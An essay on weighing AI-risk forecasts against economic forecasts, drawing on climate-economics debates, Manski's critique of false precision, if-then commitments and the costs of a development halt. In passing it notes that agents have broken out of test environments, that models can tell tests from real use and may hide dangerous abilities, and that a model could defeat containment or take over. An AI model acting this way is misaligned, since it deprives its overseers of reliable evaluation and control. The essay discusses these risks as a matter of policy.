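Evidence about capabilities is easy to overcount. One improved model may set records on five tests, but the records all have the same cause. Someone who counted each record as separate evidence, and doubled the odds against Acemoglu's assumption each time, would cut their confidence in his forecast from 80% to 11% because of one model.

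### Applying the same test to alarm

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that allowing for error in an argument lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument implies a 50% chance of an AI takeover, but you are only 20% confident in the argument and would otherwise put the chance at 1%. The overall chance is then 10.8%, which is much lower than 50% but still high for a catastrophe. Almost all of that 10.8% comes from the possibility that the argument is right, so the alarming argument most needs checking in this case.

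This adjustment suits the output of a scenario or model better than a personal estimate. Christiano presumably allowed for being wrong when he estimated 10% for the next year. Lowering that number again for the same doubts would count them twice, though someone who thinks Christiano is overconfident can still choose a lower number.

Models that predict serious harm are sometimes wrong. In April 2024, scientists at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a study in *Nature* estimating how much climate change would damage the world economy. A network of central banks and financial regulators used it to update its climate scenarios, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*. Other researchers then found serious problems. The Potsdam scientists told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed with the criticisms and had corrected their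 data and method. They retracted the paper in December 2025. The corrected version showed less damage, according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025). Regulators who relied on the original would have overprepared, but the retraction does not show that climate change is harmless.

### Exact numbers and honest ranges

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has long criticised the false precision of policy forecasts. His paper *Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (2011) classifies the ways analysts claim to know too much. In "duelling certitudes", rivals make exact but contradictory predictions, each depending on unverified assumptions. In "wishful extrapolation", analysts apply a finding to circumstances where it may not hold. Acemoglu's use of a computer-vision figure for chatbots was also an extrapolation, though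 he was open about it.

Manski prefers ranges because weaker assumptions give a less exact but more trustworthy answer. Acemoglu's formula gives a ten-year gain in total factor productivity of 0.66% to 8.6%, depending on how many tasks firms automate and how much labour they save. A finance ministry may need a single number for its budget, but it can check whether its plans would work at both ends of the range. Alarming forecasts should also come as ranges. For example, the time until AI makes programmers 20 times as fast ranged from 15 to 44 months under the assumptions considered earlier.

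### The precedent in climate economics

Economists have argued for decades about whether a model that predicts modest climate damage justifies gradual policy. William Nordhaus built one of the first models to combine the climate with the economy. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he recalls that most early analyses recommended modest emissions cuts at first and much tighter limits in later decades.

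Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, shows how much such results depended on the inputs. Nordhaus estimated that each tonne of carbon dioxide did about $20 of damage or less, while the British economist Nicholas Stern estimated over $200. Much of the difference came from the discount rate, which determines how much less a future loss counts than a present one. At Nordhaus's rate of about 5.5% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as 47 cents today, compared with $14 at Stern's rate of about 2%. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, correctly objected that Stern's case for urgent cuts depended decisively on his assumptions, but the case for gradual cuts also depended decisively on assumptions.

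Pindyck's other main objection was to the damage formulas. Modellers chose curves that gave small losses for small rises in temperature, such as 4% of GDP for 4 °C of warming, and then applied them to much larger rises. With the type of curve Nordhaus used, a 4% loss at 4 °C implies a loss of about 21% at 10 °C. An economy growing by 2% a year would make that up in 12 years. Yet the Earth hasn't been that hot for hundreds of millions of years, and nobody has data on what such a change would do to an economy.

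In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that these extremes might matter more than everything else in the calculation. He guessed that there was a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10 °C if governments tightened their policies only gradually, and called his numbers "unbelievably crude". But he argued that because people have no experience of such warming, they can't be sure that the probability of even worse outcomes falls fast enough for those outcomes to be ignored.

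Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that costs $100 billion, and each worse kind is a tenth as likely as the one before. If each costs three times as much as the one before, they add $1 billion, $300 million, $90 million and so on to the average loss, and planners can ignore the rarest. If each costs 20 times as much, they add $1 billion, $2 billion, $4 billion and so on, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians call this second kind of distribution fat-tailed. Weitzman concluded that economists who leave out the tail should have to explain why.

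Nordhaus agreed that rare disasters can be extremely important, but he thought Weitzman's result depended on special conditions. One condition was that total ruin is infinitely bad, which would mean the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact. Nordhaus also pointed out that Weitzman's theorem doesn't include policies for reducing the risk. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, their size would be no reason to spend more on stopping them.

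Nordhaus's test for whether very unlikely disasters matter to a decision works for AI too. Someone writing a building code might plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000. If the safe distance from the fault soon stops changing, rarer earthquakes don't matter to the decision. An official could likewise add less and less likely AI disasters to an analysis and see whether the best policy changes.

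Later research has favoured Nordhaus on the science. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated a chance of about 90% that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 2 to 5 °C, which makes warming on the scale Weitzman considered less likely. But nobody could have known in 2009 that the range would narrow. Pindyck recommended treating climate policy as insurance. Analysts would agree on rough but plausible probabilities of catastrophe, as they did for nuclear war during the Cold War. Meanwhile, governments would start with a modest carbon tax and adjust it as they learned more.

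Like these climate models, economic models of AI apply evidence from small changes to large ones. They are a worse guide to danger, because the climate models were at least designed to estimate damage, while Acemoglu's model estimates a benefit. Climate policy also has more time to adjust, since warming builds up over decades, while AI capabilities can change greatly within a year. Even Nordhaus's gradual policy meant starting to cut emissions immediately.

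### Invented probabilities, tiny chances and harmful precautions

An obvious objection to these calculations is that someone has to make up the probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large trials to rely on either. Decisions about risk, including the decision to do nothing, often depend on rough and disputed expert judgements.

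That doesn't make a guess accurate, but a decision may not need an accurate one. In the invented example, the programme is worth buying at any probability above 3%, so people who put the chance at 5% and people who put it at 40% can agree to buy it. The method fails when some people say 0.1% and others say 40%, as is roughly the case for an AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that arithmetic can't settle such a disagreement.

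Another complaint is that a large enough imagined loss could justify anything. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a mugger with no weapon gets a man's wallet by promising him an astronomical reward. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. This answer works only where there is no plausible way for the disaster to happen, and with AI there is one, since agents have already broken out of test environments. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But a sceptic who thinks the chance is one in a billion has no duty to make huge sacrifices just because the loss would be enormous.

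Precautions can also do harm, which counts as part of their cost. The people who design a precaution can be as wrong about how it will work as economists are about growth. Suppose the $3 billion programme also had a 1% chance of causing a $400 billion mistake. That would raise its average cost by $4 billion, to $7 billion, and the programme would no longer be worth its average saving of $5.8 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor warn of this kind of mistake when they say that drastic measures could concentrate power.

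Using several independent safeguards reduces the share of failures that get through. If three safeguards each stop 80% of failures, fewer than 1% get past all three. The share will be higher if the safeguards have a common weakness, such as relying on the same AI system to spot problems.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which governments commissioned after an AI summit in 2023. Acemoglu and Narayanan were among its senior advisers, but the report recommends no particular policies, so their involvement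 doesn't mean they agree about what to do.

Measures that would be useful under every forecast avoid much of the dilemma. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) looks for measures that people could support whether they expected AI to destroy many jobs soon, change work over decades or create more jobs than it eliminated. Tawil recommends better data and small trials of wage insurance, which pays part of the difference in wages when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. Research suggests that wage insurance raised the long-term earnings of people who lost jobs to foreign trade.

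The case for retraining is less clear. The effects of one large US programme faded, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete. Tawil also cites research suggesting that technical courses raise wages, while courses in sales or services probably don't. But technical jobs seem to be among the most exposed to AI. Tawil therefore suggests testing short courses and training at work before spending heavily on them.

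Such measures are deliberately modest, and Tawil considers only jobs. A government that took only these measures would be poorly prepared for a severe cyberattack or a loss of control over AI.

For those dangers, governments and companies can agree in advance on what they will do if AI reaches a certain level of capability, even if they disagree about when that will happen. Bengio and colleagues call these "if-then commitments". A company might promise, for example, not to release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until it has added specific safeguards. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they would manage risks as their models became more capable, and several of these documents contain such commitments.

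The commitments depend on reliable tests and enforcement. Bengio and colleagues report that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. Outsiders also have no established way to check a company's judgement that a risk is acceptable. In 2025 several companies added safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that a model would help novices make biological weapons. Adding safeguards when tests are inconclusive is sensible for dangerous abilities, because an inconclusive test doesn't show that a model is safe.

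A trigger also has to come early enough to leave time to build the safeguard. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build and the relevant capability doubles every five months, which is how fast Kokotajlo expects the extra speed that AI gives programmers to double. The capability will grow about twelvefold in that time, so people would have to start building when it was at about a twelfth of the dangerous level. If it doubled every ten months, they could wait until it was at about 30% of that level.

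Information can be worth buying even if it prevents no harm by itself. In the invented example, the government gains $2.8 billion on average if it immediately buys the $3 billion programme. Suppose a study could first establish whether the economic model was right. The government would then buy the programme only in the one case in five where the model was wrong. It would gain $22 billion in that case, or $4.4 billion on average, so the study is worth up to $1.6 billion. A real study would be less conclusive and so worth less. A study that delayed the programme until it was too late would be worth nothing.

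### Three measures compared

These rules give different answers for measures that differ in cost and in how easily a government can undo them.

| Measure | Cost | Ease of undoing it | When to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better data on how people use AI at work | Low | Easy | Now |
| Compulsory outside tests of the most capable models, with a power to delay release | Moderate | Fairly easy at first | Build the capacity now and use the power when a model crosses a set threshold |
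| A halt to training more capable models | Depends heavily on the forecast | Easy to lift, but its effects may last | Prepare now and halt only on strong evidence of danger |

Better data would help whichever forecast is right. Tawil suggests that the Labor Department work with AI developers and payroll companies to measure how much firms use AI, not just whether they use it. Firms would have to do some extra paperwork, and the government would have to protect people's privacy. If the data turned out to be useless, the government could stop collecting them.

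Compulsory testing is harder to justify under every forecast, because it slows down useful products and favours companies that can afford it. But a government could recruit testers now, start by testing models without delaying any, and set the thresholds for delay in advance. The law could expire after a few years unless legislators renewed it, which would reduce the danger of locking in a bad system. Since models may behave differently in tests, the testers would also need to see reports of what the models had done inside the company.

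The smaller the economic effects people expect from AI, the less they should expect a halt in AI development to cost, even if they think a halt is unnecessary. Acemoglu expects AI to raise US GDP by about 1% to 1.5% over ten years, or 0.1% to 0.15% a year. If a one-year halt delayed all of that progress by a year, output would be roughly $30 billion to $45 billion a year lower until the economy caught up. This is probably an overestimate, because firms would keep adopting existing models. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI makes GDP 32% higher by 2030, so a lost year could cost trillions of dollars.

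Whether a halt would be worth its downsides depends on how much danger it would remove. It could do more harm than good if a less careful country kept developing AI, or if the few officials who enforced the halt gained too much power, and lifting it later might not reverse those effects. But if development continued and led to a takeover, nobody could reverse that either. It would be strong evidence for halting if a model repeatedly defeated well-designed containment, or if AI systems were doing most AI research and people could no longer check their work. People who would vote against a halt today could still want governments to start building the equipment to verify one, since preparing it would take a year or two.
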